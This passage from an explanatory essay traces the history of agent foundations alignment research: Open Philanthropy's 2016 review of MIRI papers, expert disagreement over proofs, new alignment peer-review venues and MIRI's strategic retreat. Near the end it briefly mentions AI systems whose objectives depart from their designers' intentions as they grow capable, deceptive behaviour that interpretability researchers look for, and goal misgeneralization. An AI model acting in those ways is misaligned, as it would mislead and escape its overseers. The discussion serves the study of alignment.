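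The same paper cites a 2025 result by Qiu, which shows that no method of combining many people's preferences can satisfy certain natural requirements of fairness and independence all at once, given realistic limits on what a system can learn. This resembles Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about voting. The result matters for deep learning because developers who train a model on many people's feedback have to combine that feedback somehow. They can still choose which requirement to give up, just as people still hold elections despite Arrow's theorem.

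*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) claims far more, concluding that no computational approach to AI safety can work, including debate, automated verification and research into how networks work internally. It argues that debate, for example, fails because it needs universal approximation, the ability of neural networks to imitate almost any function. But universal approximation is a property of a family of networks, and the fact that some network in the family behaves terribly doesn't mean that the one a developer has trained does. Baker, Gill and Solovay could point to which step in a proof would still work with any oracle, so other people knew what to change. A result that rules out every method alike doesn't show designers what to change.

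## Whether experts can agree on a verdict

Counterexamples and impossibility theorems help a field only if competent people read them and judge their value, as specialists do in mathematics. In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to get a similar verdict on MIRI's agent foundations research, and it published enough of the record for outsiders to see where the experts agreed.

### How Open Philanthropy set up its review

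Open Philanthropy had long found MIRI hard to assess. MIRI worked outside academia, often on topics that don't belong to any one academic subfield, so few people clearly had the background to judge it. The funder asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months. It preferred work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. Five results went into the review:

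- "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", in which Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar enabled a theorem prover (software that builds and checks formal proofs) to reason about its own proofs
- an unfinished draft by Kosoy on "optimal predictors", a probabilistic relative of approximation algorithms
- the paper on inductive coherence, MIRI's method for respecting logical relationships
- the paper on learning from results that may arrive very late
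- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four papers in detail. The funder also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as external reviewers. It found only one external reviewer for the theorem-proving paper, because few people had the right background. No outsider reviewed logical induction, which MIRI wanted to keep confidential at the time. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, heard a presentation of it and wrote reviews.

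The external reviewers had to assess the arguments, their novelty, how hard the results were to get, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. Only the advisers had to say whether the work would make AI safer. Dewey spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda, mainly its relevance to safety, and often talked with MIRI's staff. At the end, the advisers and three Open Philanthropy staff members met for a day to compare impressions.

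### What Open Philanthropy concluded

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from advanced AI compared with other research the funder might support. It was less sure of the second conclusion. Some advisers thought versions of MIRI's approach could be very valuable if pursued well.

The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers thought all of it together was about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and that a student with a supervisor would get substantially more done. The main exception was the theorem-proving paper, which its external reviewer found technically impressive. Kosoy's draft received very mixed reviews.

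The advisers generally didn't think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for safety. Some thought solutions could be useful but would be hard to find. They agreed most strongly that this work was especially unlikely to help if, within 20 years, somebody used deep learning to develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Referees couldn't have reached that judgement by checking proofs, because it depends on a forecast about technology.

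Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year instead. One reason it made the grant was that it didn't fully trust its own verdict. Christiano had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, and Open Philanthropy suspected this might be because he understood the problem better. Open Philanthropy also wanted to recognize MIRI's early writing on how to give an AI the right values, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

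### What the published reviews say

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, three of each paper. The reviews of the theorem-proving paper are the most favourable.

That paper addresses a version of the Löbian obstacle in which a program updates itself only after proving the update sound. Fallenstein and Kumar used a series of assumptions, each adding the existence of one more extremely large set. A statement proved inside the modelled system with n such sets is true if n + 1 of them exist. A program could therefore go through any chosen number of rounds of checking, but not an unlimited number.

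The external reviewer called this an important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately. The reviewer noticed that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program. Both advisers doubted that the problem would matter. One expected AI systems to rely on heuristics, using logic only when it was convenient. The other nevertheless wrote that anyone who thought the question had an obvious answer had probably not engaged seriously with MIRI's argument.

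Soares replied in the published comments that if heuristics approximate a method that doesn't work, they probably won't work well either. He traced most of the disagreement to two questions that aren't about the theorem prover: how hard it is to align a very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research can change which kind of AI people build first.

Nobody reported an error in the inductive coherence paper. One external reviewer thought its theorems seemed correct but saw no reason to focus on the properties they guaranteed. The reviewer also suspected that no program could determine how close its estimates were to their final values, and Garrabrant and colleagues later proved a similar limitation for logical induction. The other external reviewer was not extremely impressed, but said the paper's significance was largely subjective and others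 might feel differently. An adviser saw more promise in research on existing learning systems, such as work on a method that corrects their tendency to overestimate how good a situation is. Soares agreed this was good research, but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

The paper on late results fared worst, and its reviewers did find problems in the mathematics. One external reviewer wrote that several flaws in the proofs made it impossible to establish that the main theorem was valid. For example, the proof used a formula for the chance that a sum exceeds a fixed threshold, but the threshold in the proof was random. If the threshold were the sum itself, the sum would be certain to reach it, yet the formula would give a probability below 1. The reviewer suggested a fix for this step and suspected that the whole proof could be repaired with considerable effort.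 The other external reviewer complained of hand-waving and wasn't convinced that all the arguments were correct.

Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's authors, wrote clarifications of some disputed steps, and MIRI added them to the paper.

These two reviewers also disagreed about how hard the work was. One thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two, while the other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and perhaps a month or two to write a correct proof. They disagreed about earlier work too. One knew of none on unbounded delays, but the other cited a 2013 theorem that covers them if they don't grow too quickly. Both thought the paper added little, but they differed on technical questions as well as on its importance.

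### Soares's predictions

Before the reviews, Soares estimated the chance that reviewers would consider each paper "bad", "meh" or "good". The reviewers didn't use these labels, so the comparison is approximate.

| Paper | Forecast for external reviewers (bad / meh / good) | What they wrote | Forecast for advisers on AI risk (bad / meh / good) | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | 25% / 65% / 10% | An important milestone | 55% / 30% / 15% | One found it fairly typical of safety research, the other less promising than usual |
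| Inductive coherence | 20% / 60% / 20% | One found it not particularly interesting, the other was not extremely impressed | 45% / 35% / 20% | Between no special claim to relevance and less promising than usual |
| Late results | 35% / 57% / 8% | Doubtful proofs and little new | Similar to inductive coherence | Less promising than usual, or no special claim to relevance |
| Optimal predictors | 40% / 35% / 25% | Unpublished | Similar to inductive coherence | Unpublished |

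Soares correctly predicted that inductive coherence would get a lukewarm reception, but underestimated the theorem-proving paper. Soares also wrote that it would be quite surprising if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but a reviewer of the late-results paper did find such flaws.

Soares's forecast about the advisers held up better. He said he would be very surprised if an adviser claimed to understand exactly why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty and still thought the inductive coherence paper had no bearing on it. The adviser who reviewed that paper wrote that a misjudgement was very possible. The adviser who reviewed the late-results paper wasn't sure which obstacles MIRI had in mind, and had to guess.

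MIRI (2016) described the reviews as generally negative, considered most of the criticisms reasonable, and said they mostly matched Soares's low-confidence predictions. It suggested that its explanations might be weak, or that the results might be inherently hard to assess from the papers alone.

According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had much more discussion than they had time for. If that was true, the negative reviews were weak evidence that the work was poor. Suppose good theoretical work impresses an outside reviewer 20% of the time and poor work does so 5% of the time. An unimpressed reviewer then lowers the odds that the work is good by only about a sixth, while an impressed one multiplies them by four. The flaws in the proofs of the late results were better evidence, because a reader could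 check them without sharing MIRI's aims.

The choice of papers may also have made the review less informative. Soares considered inductive coherence and the late-results paper a single result, which was interesting because their simplest methods fitted together so badly. Soares had also listed a paper on how agents can reason about one another, and gave it a more than 40% chance of impressing external reviewers, but it was not among the five results.

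### A dispute about a standard simplification

One exchange shows why the reviewers and MIRI struggled to resolve their disagreements. The late-results paper resembles work in online learning, where an algorithm makes repeated predictions and learns from the outcomes. An external reviewer asked why the paper hadn't considered the field's simplest algorithm, which gives exponentially more weight to predictors with better records.

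Soares replied that this algorithm fails on the paper's example, in which one coin toss determines a long run of outcomes, and that reducing the weight of old outcomes doesn't solve the problem. Anyone who knows online learning can test this reply by running the algorithm on the example.

An adviser objected more broadly that familiar methods should make the problem fairly easy, because the paper assumes that one of the available predictors is already the best possible. The paper proves that its algorithm eventually does as well as the best predictor on individual predictions and not just on average, which is an unusually strong guarantee. But the adviser couldn't see why anyone needed this guarantee, or tell whether the proof was complicated because of it or because the authors were unfamiliar with earlier work.

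Soares answered that the unusual guarantee was the goal. MIRI wanted an algorithm that observes the results of all possible computations and learns to predict the predictable ones. He had predicted that reviewers would propose standard simplifications, most of which "would break the correspondence" with the problem MIRI was trying to study.

Researchers could give the same answer in defense of a pointless paper. A reviewer can accept it more easily if they name a case in which the simpler method fails, as Soares did for the weighting algorithm. The reviewer also needs an explanation of the intended problem to judge whether it is worth solving, and Soares admitted that the notation was more unusual than necessary. MIRI's view later gained some support, because the two papers led to logical induction, which achieved more than either.

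### One favourable review and $3.75 million

In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI with $1.25 million a year for three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It had expected to wait longer before considering an increase.

The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers and the machine learning community in general considered this researcher outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's whole approach.

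Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, based on most of its advisers' opinions and arguments, but it had become more confident that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. It said that it wouldn't normally make such a grant because of one review, but that this review mattered because it already had reasons to support MIRI. Dewey explained his continuing doubts in an essay the same year.

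The renewal was a reasonable bet, but it didn't mean experts agreed. One enthusiastic review is weaker evidence when a funder has asked many people. At the rates in the earlier example, poor work shown to 20 independent reviewers would impress at least one about 64% of the time. The reviewer's reputation makes luck a less likely explanation for the praise, though the review was more about technical quality than about whether logical induction would make AI safer.

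### How far mathematicians agree

Mathematicians don't always agree about proofs either. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) describes an experiment in which Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock tracked the eye movements of mathematicians and undergraduates as they checked arguments. Every mathematician rejected the arguments with clear mistakes, while undergraduates did so about half the time. For arguments with debatable validity, the two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

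In a larger study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether one debatable argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and people who rejected it were more confident than people who accepted it.

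The disagreement seems to be concentrated in unusual cases. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians and found a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a proof that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer, but recognized that both were atypical and that many colleagues might judge them differently.

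Mathematicians can also agree on how well a proof explains a result, as well as on whether it is valid. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, asked 38 mathematicians to compare several proofs of the same proposition by how well they explained it, and found extremely high agreement. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to judge theory by the understanding it provides. But the mathematicians had an easier task than Open Philanthropy's advisers, who had to compare an unfamiliar research program with everything else a funder might support.

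These studies mostly concern short arguments, and research papers are harder to check. *RMA*, a 2026 paper about AI systems for research mathematics, used at least three experts for each problem from the First Proof test. For the first batch, it counted a solution as correct if every expert accepted it, incorrect if every expert rejected it, and inconclusive otherwise. The late-results paper might have been inconclusive under that rule, since two external reviewers doubted its proofs while an adviser considered its technical quality reasonable.

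### The dispute over the abc conjecture

The best-known modern failure to agree on a proof concerns the abc conjecture, which is about whole numbers that share no factors and satisfy a + b = c. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c is usually larger than c. For 5 + 16 = 21, the product is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, but for 3 + 125 = 128, it is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, which is smaller than c. The conjecture is that for any power greater than 1, however close to 1, c is larger than the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

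Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced a proof of the abc conjecture in 2012, in four long papers that introduced his own theory. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited Kyoto to discuss it and concluded that an essential step had a gap. Mochizuki replied that they had simplified the theory by treating different copies of an object as the same, which removed what made the proof work. Soares defended the late-results paper with the same kind of argument.

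*Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) examines why the usual ways of settling such a dispute failed. Mochizuki appealed to his own expertise and that of his closest colleagues, while much of the mathematical world relied on Scholze's expertise in number theory. Publication of the papers in a peer-reviewed journal persuaded few critics. The number theorist Frank Calegari had written in 2017 that publication would be nearly irrelevant, because somebody has to be able to explain the argument, not just say they have read it and found it correct.

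*Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* argues that people would have to resolve the dispute before they could translate the proof into a formal language, because the translation requires a detailed understanding of every step. This argument is weaker now that AI models can formalize some research proofs within a day. A complete formal proof would show that the conjecture is true, but a failed attempt would be much less conclusive, because Mochizuki's supporters could say that the translators had misunderstood the theory.

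The abc dispute shows that mathematicians can disagree even about whether a proof is correct when few people understand the theory behind it. But the dispute is famous partly because it is so unusual, and both sides agree on what the conjecture says and that a proof would be a major achievement. Another mathematician could settle whether the conjecture is true without using Mochizuki's theory. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had no similarly agreed goal, and they disagreed mostly about whether MIRI's problems were worth solving.

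### Forum votes and small meetings

Since 2016, alignment theorists have set up more ways to judge one another's work. The quickest is voting on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the work first appears. Votes show that readers liked a post, but not whether they checked its proofs. LessWrong also holds an annual review to choose the roughly 50 posts that have held up best. Posts become eligible only after a delay, so those from 2024 had to wait until the end of 2025. The site's staff write, in a note on posts such as *Announcing ILIAD*, that the review is "hopefully" better than votes at recognizing lasting value.

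The founders of a new alignment journal think forum feedback is extremely uneven, and that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. The error in the lemma about natural latents went unnoticed for weeks, which is consistent with their view.

Meetings let researchers question each other in person. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for about 35 places at a five-day meeting at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in a series. Its topics included decision theory, logical induction and abstractions. Selecting attendees is different from judging their papers. A small group of specialists may find mistakes quickly, but outsiders can't easily learn what the group concluded.

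Iliad's main conference, ILIAD, is larger. Iliad planned for 150 to 200 people at the third meeting, in August 2026, and attendees could propose and lead their own sessions (*Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID*). The conference has also experimented with formal peer review.

### The ILIAD proceedings

About 120 people attended the first ILIAD conference in 2024, and its organizers later published nine papers. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) write that the process took more than eight months, though they thought it should take two at most. They randomly assigned each author two other submissions to review, often outside the author's expertise. They found it harder than expected to apply a consistent standard, but considered the overall quality good.

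For the 2025 conference, *Announcing ILIAD2* promised peer review and invited authors whose papers were provisionally accepted to give featured talks. The organizers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. For each accepted paper, one reviewer could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of its strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. The initial reviews arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors after the conference.

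The Alignment Journal has published some of these abstracts. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann wrote one for a paper in which Abram Demski continues his work on when an agent will trust itself. He writes that readers expecting new mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic, because the paper's main contribution is to clarify concepts. He also warns that the theorems depend on strong assumptions, and that the framework suits the decision theory Demski favours better than it suits some rival theories.

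Herrmann thinks Demski's definition of a fair decision problem could be useful outside the paper. Many ways of comparing decision theories assume an answer to the question in dispute. If theorists agreed on which problems were fair tests, they might be able to compare the theories without assuming an answer.

Another abstract concerns a version of ARC's no-coincidence conjecture for neural networks. The reviewer calls its main result a fairly straightforward extension of known work, but useful. This is more informative than a single grade because it separates difficulty from usefulness. However, these public assessments are a biased sample, because only accepted papers receive them and authors who strongly object can withdraw.

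### A journal for alignment theory

The Alignment Journal, which grew out of the same circle, began inviting submissions from selected authors in September 2026 and planned to open them to everyone in October. Its eight senior editors include Kosoy. Its seven advisers include Christiano, Geoffrey Irving of Resolution and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. Christiano advised Open Philanthropy during its 2016 review, and Kosoy wrote one of the papers it examined, so the pool of qualified judges is still small.

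The Alignment Journal has three main criteria for accepting a paper. The claims must be correct, the paper must improve people's principled understanding of intelligent systems, and it should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The journal accepts conceptual arguments if they are "precise enough to be wrong". It also seeks negative results, including refutations of published work and failed attempts to formalize an idea.

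A senior editor usually recruits another editor to run each review. Submitted papers appear on the journal's website, where researchers can volunteer to review them. Such volunteering might have helped in 2016, when Open Philanthropy found only one external reviewer for the theorem-proving paper. The founders plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000. Under one proposed scheme, an ordinary review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived a week early. An excellent review that arrived two weeks early would earn $1,500 if its author also wrote the reviewer abstract.

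Payment may make reviews quicker and more thorough, but it won't necessarily make reviewers agree about a paper's value. The editors could measure agreement by sending some papers to two separate groups of reviewers and comparing their verdicts on each criterion.

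## Whether past agent foundations work made progress

The Alignment Journal will judge new papers one at a time. Funders and researchers also have to decide whether the older papers added up to anything, and when they argue about it they often mean different things by progress. There are at least four claims they might be making:

- Researchers proved new theorems.
- Questions that used to be muddled became clearer.
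- People outside the field used its ideas.
- AI became safer, or at least more likely to be safe.

Hardly anyone disputes the claim about theorems. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, listed MIRI's achievements, including logical induction, programs that cooperate by proving things about each other, and reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device, so idealized agents can use it to reason about each other without an endless regress. Soares also reported a solution to the original version of the tiling problem and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually," but outsiders can't count that result as a theorem until they have seen the proof.

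### Whether the questions became clearer

MIRI aimed for deconfusion, its word for making a muddled question clear enough to state and work on. Soares describes it as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". At ten, Soares couldn't understand how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, or what happened if you subtracted infinity from both sides. Ten years later Soares was no longer confused, despite not being a better mathematician than the people who were confused about infinity in 1700, because later mathematicians had worked out clearer concepts and passed them on.

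One test of deconfusion, as with Armstrong's off switch, is whether newcomers avoid mistakes that experts used to make. Soares thinks the study of AI risk passes this test. In 1998 serious people said we could just unplug a dangerous AI, but by 2018 a 14-year-old could get past such ideas by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. This is real progress, though it came mostly from arguments in prose, and theorems contributed little.

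Soares claims less for the mathematics, saying that logical induction offers "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" when they discuss unproved statements, but not a full answer. *Deconfusion*, a page from a wiki under Dovetail's name, says of the field as a whole that researchers have strong intuitions that they should be able to define certain formal objects and prove things about them, but haven't succeeded yet because they are still very confused.

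Researchers' own sense of how well their work is going is a poor guide to its progress. In 2017 MIRI began a second program, in which engineers built software to test ideas about alignment and looked for a new foundation for AI to replace the usual methods of machine learning. In November 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected this research to die soon. A year later MIRI thought it was making steady progress, though the concrete results were disappointing. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". MIRI's researchers had misjudged it despite having full access to its unpublished results.

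MIRI also tried to forecast its progress. Its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) records that Garrabrant took over from Soares in predicting how much MIRI would achieve each year, and divided its alignment research into five areas. Such forecasts could make a useful record, but only if people outside the team can tell how much it achieved.

### Dewey's doubts about a complete theory

In a 2017 essay, Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy asked whether research on what MIRI called highly reliable agent design would make AI safer. Highly reliable agent design is the attempt to describe the basics of reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way. It includes logical uncertainty, decision theory and trust in successors. Dewey treated corrigibility and the problem of giving an AI the right values as separate topics.

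Dewey often came away from conversations with MIRI without a crisp account of why it thought the work was necessary. Open Philanthropy tried to write down detailed versions of the argument, but none of them seemed to capture MIRI's views well. Dewey fell back on a simple one:

1. Advanced AI will have huge effects, and people won't be able to intervene once some systems are capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
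3. Even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic.
4. So the way to avoid catastrophe is to understand reasoning and decision-making deeply first.

Soares thought this was a decent summary but wanted to change the third step. In his version, mistakes that look small early in the design can make a system extremely hard to align later. He compared them to a choice programmers made in the early 1970s, when they designed the language C to mark where a piece of text ends instead of storing its length. That choice was still a major source of security flaws decades later. Soares didn't expect an AI's code to be free of bugs. He thought the most likely result of a serious design flaw was that the AI wouldn't work.

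Dewey agreed that AIXI and other existing models were unsatisfactory accounts of how an AI should think, mostly for MIRI's reasons. But he couldn't find a single case of anyone using a complete description of ideal reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in an actual AI system. He could report only that two accomplished machine learning researchers found AIXI a useful source of inspiration. He put the chance that MIRI's theories would apply to early advanced AI at roughly 25%, and thought it was lower if such AI arrived soon and resembled the machine learning of 2017.

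Dewey was also troubled that so few AI researchers were enthusiastic about MIRI's work, after a review in which most had been lukewarm. He thought good basic science should win over a reasonable number of outsiders even if its style is unfamiliar. His own essay gives a counterexample in MIRI's decision theory. He was pretty sure it was a significant advance in philosophy, mainly because of conversations with the very few philosophers he knew to have studied it seriously. Even so, it had gained few supporters among philosophers, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. The same might have been true of MIRI's other work, but Dewey knew of no similar endorsement from experts who had examined it. The enthusiastic review of logical induction behind Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant is a single endorsement of this kind.

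Finally, Dewey thought there was about a 75% chance that other research was more promising than MIRI's, especially research on training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. With that training, a very harmful decision would have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed, and the AI could check with people when it met something unfamiliar.

Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research, and about 10% once he accounted for the other research. He still wanted somebody to fund the work, because 10% is a lot for a problem of this size and few other funders would. He thought MIRI was already about the right size. His essay therefore addresses which research is most likely to make AI safer, and MIRI's theorems could be good even if he is right.

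In the discussion that followed, Dewey asked for examples of the failures the theory was supposed to prevent. Soares had said that MIRI didn't study logical uncertainty with a particular failure in mind. Another reply defending MIRI listed some predictable kinds of failure, such as an AI whose objective matches its designers' intentions while it is weak but departs from them as it becomes more capable. The reply added that there usually isn't a simple relationship between one open problem and one failure, and that the research should help with many failures at once. Basic science may work this way, and Soares named Turing and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, as models. But without a simple relationship between problems and failures, critics can't look for a particular accident that the theory should have prevented.

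### Whether anyone has applied the mathematics to language models

Dewey wrote that trying to apply these descriptions to AI systems would be very informative, and was the most likely way for him to become more confident in the research. In June 2026, the critic who had lectured on the field in Tokyo complained that people had hardly tried to do this.

In this critic's view, agent foundations hasn't caught up with deep learning. Most of its programs date from about 2014 and study idealized agents that resemble AIXI. The programs are also separate, so they have no good way to build on each other's progress, such as the progress on corrigibility. Researchers have had capable language models to examine since 2022 and could, for example, look for natural abstractions inside Claude. Another reader suggested starting with a DeepSeek model whose design and training are fully public.

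A defender of the field had already answered a similar complaint in a discussion of Manheim's essay (below). The defender argued that agent foundations is about real agents, including animals, markets, large organizations and language models, but researchers have mostly studied ideal ones because the mathematics for realistic ones doesn't exist yet. This explains why nobody has applied the theory, but the defender is conceding the critic's point.

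Dewey's forecast has held up well so far. The leading AI systems are neural networks that learn from human writing and judgements, an approach closer to the research he favoured than to MIRI's. This does not show that the systems will stay safe as they become more powerful, and theorists who expect these methods to fail think their own work will matter then.

### What MIRI concluded about its own research

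MIRI has changed direction several times. In 2000 its founders wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed a more intelligent AI would be more moral. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. According to MIRI (2024), it focused on agent foundations from 2013, then on the engineering-heavy program from 2017 to 2020.

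Soares's phrase "largely failed" referred to the engineering program, though people sometimes quote it as a verdict on agent foundations. He couldn't say whether the program had failed because of the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. One reason for giving up was that the work was going too slowly for the time he thought was left.

Agent foundations work had continued alongside it. MIRI chose two theoretical projects, infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, as its most interesting public work of 2020. Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Over the next two years the agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

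By then MIRI's leaders were very pessimistic. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence was nine years away. MIRI's strategy for 2024 put policy and public communication ahead of research, because people seemed to understand vastly less about how to align such systems than they would need to. MIRI said that not much progress had been made relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI". MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave a similar reason, that MIRI had become less hopeful about solving alignment in time and more hopeful about an international agreement to stop frontier AI development.

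Two months later MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, no longer expected such work to produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". In the same announcement, MIRI called some of the team's work "stellar". By December, MIRI (2024) was saying that progress was happening "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and it expected extinction unless governments suspended frontier research.

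So MIRI judged the research too slow but never called it fruitless. According to a footnote to the strategy, Soares and Yudkowsky also don't think people should attempt technical alignment at all at their current level of intelligence. They would prefer to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people this produces. Giving the same kind of researcher a few more decades to do the same work wouldn't address that objection.

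Others at MIRI were more hopeful. In another footnote, Lisa Thiergart dissented, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for regulators. When donors questioned MIRI's record in a discussion of its 2025 fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), an employee gave a personal opinion that the agent foundations team had been a "slam dunk", because many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. The employee also said that MIRI's big research push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee's praise for the agent foundations team is compatible with Soares and Yudkowsky's view, because it concerns clarity and influence, whereas they were asking whether the work would make AI safe in time.

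A reader of the June announcement raised a good objection, which appears with the LessWrong copy of MIRI's newsletter (2024). Pausing AI is meant to gain time, so why not support research on the problems that people would need to solve during it? The reader argued that even if they planned to hand those problems to people with enhanced intelligence, they would want to hand over as much earlier work as possible.

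A researcher whom MIRI once supported thinks that many people outside MIRI took the decision as proof that every approach of this kind was doomed. The researcher credits MIRI with important progress but says it neglected earlier research out of hubris, was poorly organized and became something of an echo chamber. If that is right, MIRI's experience is better evidence about how one organization studied the subject than about the subject itself.

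### Demski's work after MIRI

Abram Demski described the closure in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), which he wrote in August 2024 after a little over a month without a job. He says the decision and the search for money had used up much of his research time that year. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same research.

He did, and his main program is still about tiling. He hopes it will also help show when people can justifiably trust an AI.

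Demski also attributes some of the slow progress to secrecy rather than to the difficulty of the mathematics. Some of his research at MIRI was secret, and secret work gets less feedback. He thinks this slowed the research significantly, though some people at MIRI disagreed. He was also never sure what was supposed to happen if the team found something good enough.

LessWrong's *Agent foundations* index shows that Demski was still active in November 2025, when he posted *Research Reflections* and a comparison of Löb's theorem with a related result of Payor's. That spring he had supervised four people on a tiling project. He has since experimented with relying heavily on AI in his research. When MIRI decided in 2024 that the work was too slow, it was judging the pace of a few people working mostly without AI help. AI could now speed up the theoretical work, but it could also shorten the time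 available to do it.

### Whether slow progress means that the problem is hard

John Wentworth, one of the two researchers who developed natural latents, has argued that MIRI's record is weak evidence about how hard it is to find a general theory of agency, because MIRI mostly wasn't looking for one. He supports this by reviewing MIRI's projects one by one.

One of his tests is whether a result would apply to *E. coli*, a bacterium that can swim towards food but can't think about itself. He doubted that MIRI's proof-based models of agents would, and they looked to him like convenient examples from which someone might later work out a general theory. The logical induction criterion probably would apply, but he didn't expect it to reveal much about a bacterium that older theorems hadn't. "Embedded Agency" came closest, but it started with problems that MIRI was already studying and tried to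 explain why they were interesting, rather than starting with as many kinds of agent as possible and asking what they had in common.

Wentworth insisted that all of this was at least great work, but he complained that it didn't aim directly at a general theory. When he aimed at one himself, he found the subject tractable and expected fairly fast progress.

Garrabrant, who had done much of the work, disagreed. He thought MIRI's target was close enough to Wentworth's that Wentworth should treat MIRI's lack of progress as if it had pursued exactly his goal for half as long. But he added that this wasn't a large adjustment. Over the previous decade, MIRI had employed an average of about four agent foundations researchers whose work was public enough to judge. That is about 40 person-years, or 20 after Garrabrant's discount. Wentworth accepted this framing.

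They still differed about reflection, an agent's ability to reason about itself. Garrabrant thought it might be central to agency. Wentworth expected reflection to become much easier to analyse once researchers understood agents that lack it, and said he would otherwise have followed a path much more like MIRI's. He also thought a solution to the tiling problem would be suspicious if it came without progress on the general theory.

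Twenty years of one person's work is very little evidence about whether a theory exists. Mathematicians spent far more effort on the Poincaré conjecture before Perelman proved it. Those twenty years are better evidence about what a similar team would produce in the next few years, which is what MIRI had to judge. Results since then partly support Wentworth's optimism. He and Lorell proved theorems about natural latents, but these cover which concepts different minds can share, and that is at most part of a theory of agency.

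In a related argument, a reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried to find an original approach to alignment, and said that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The physicists Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but didn't complete the theory, because they were committed to older notions of space and time. In such cases outsiders see no steady progress until somebody finds the right concept. That is a good reason to fund people with different assumptions, but it doesn't help a funder identify which of them are about to succeed, because a program that will never succeed looks the same from outside.

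### Whether machine learning researchers used the ideas

In 2023 David Manheim wrote that many machine learning safety researchers were investigating problems that foundational research had identified years earlier. Readers asked for examples. One thought that a few good ones would be enough to make the case, and that it was easy to remain sceptical without them.

Manheim gave two examples of agent foundations work influencing other research. First, researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks are partly looking for the kind of deceptive behaviour that theorists had worried about. Second, goal misgeneralization, in which an AI learns a different goal from the one its developers intended, is related to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody tries hard to maximize it. Manheim added that the same concern had inspired quantilizers, agents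 that choose at random among good actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. But quantilizers are part of agent foundations research, so they aren't evidence that it influenced anybody else.

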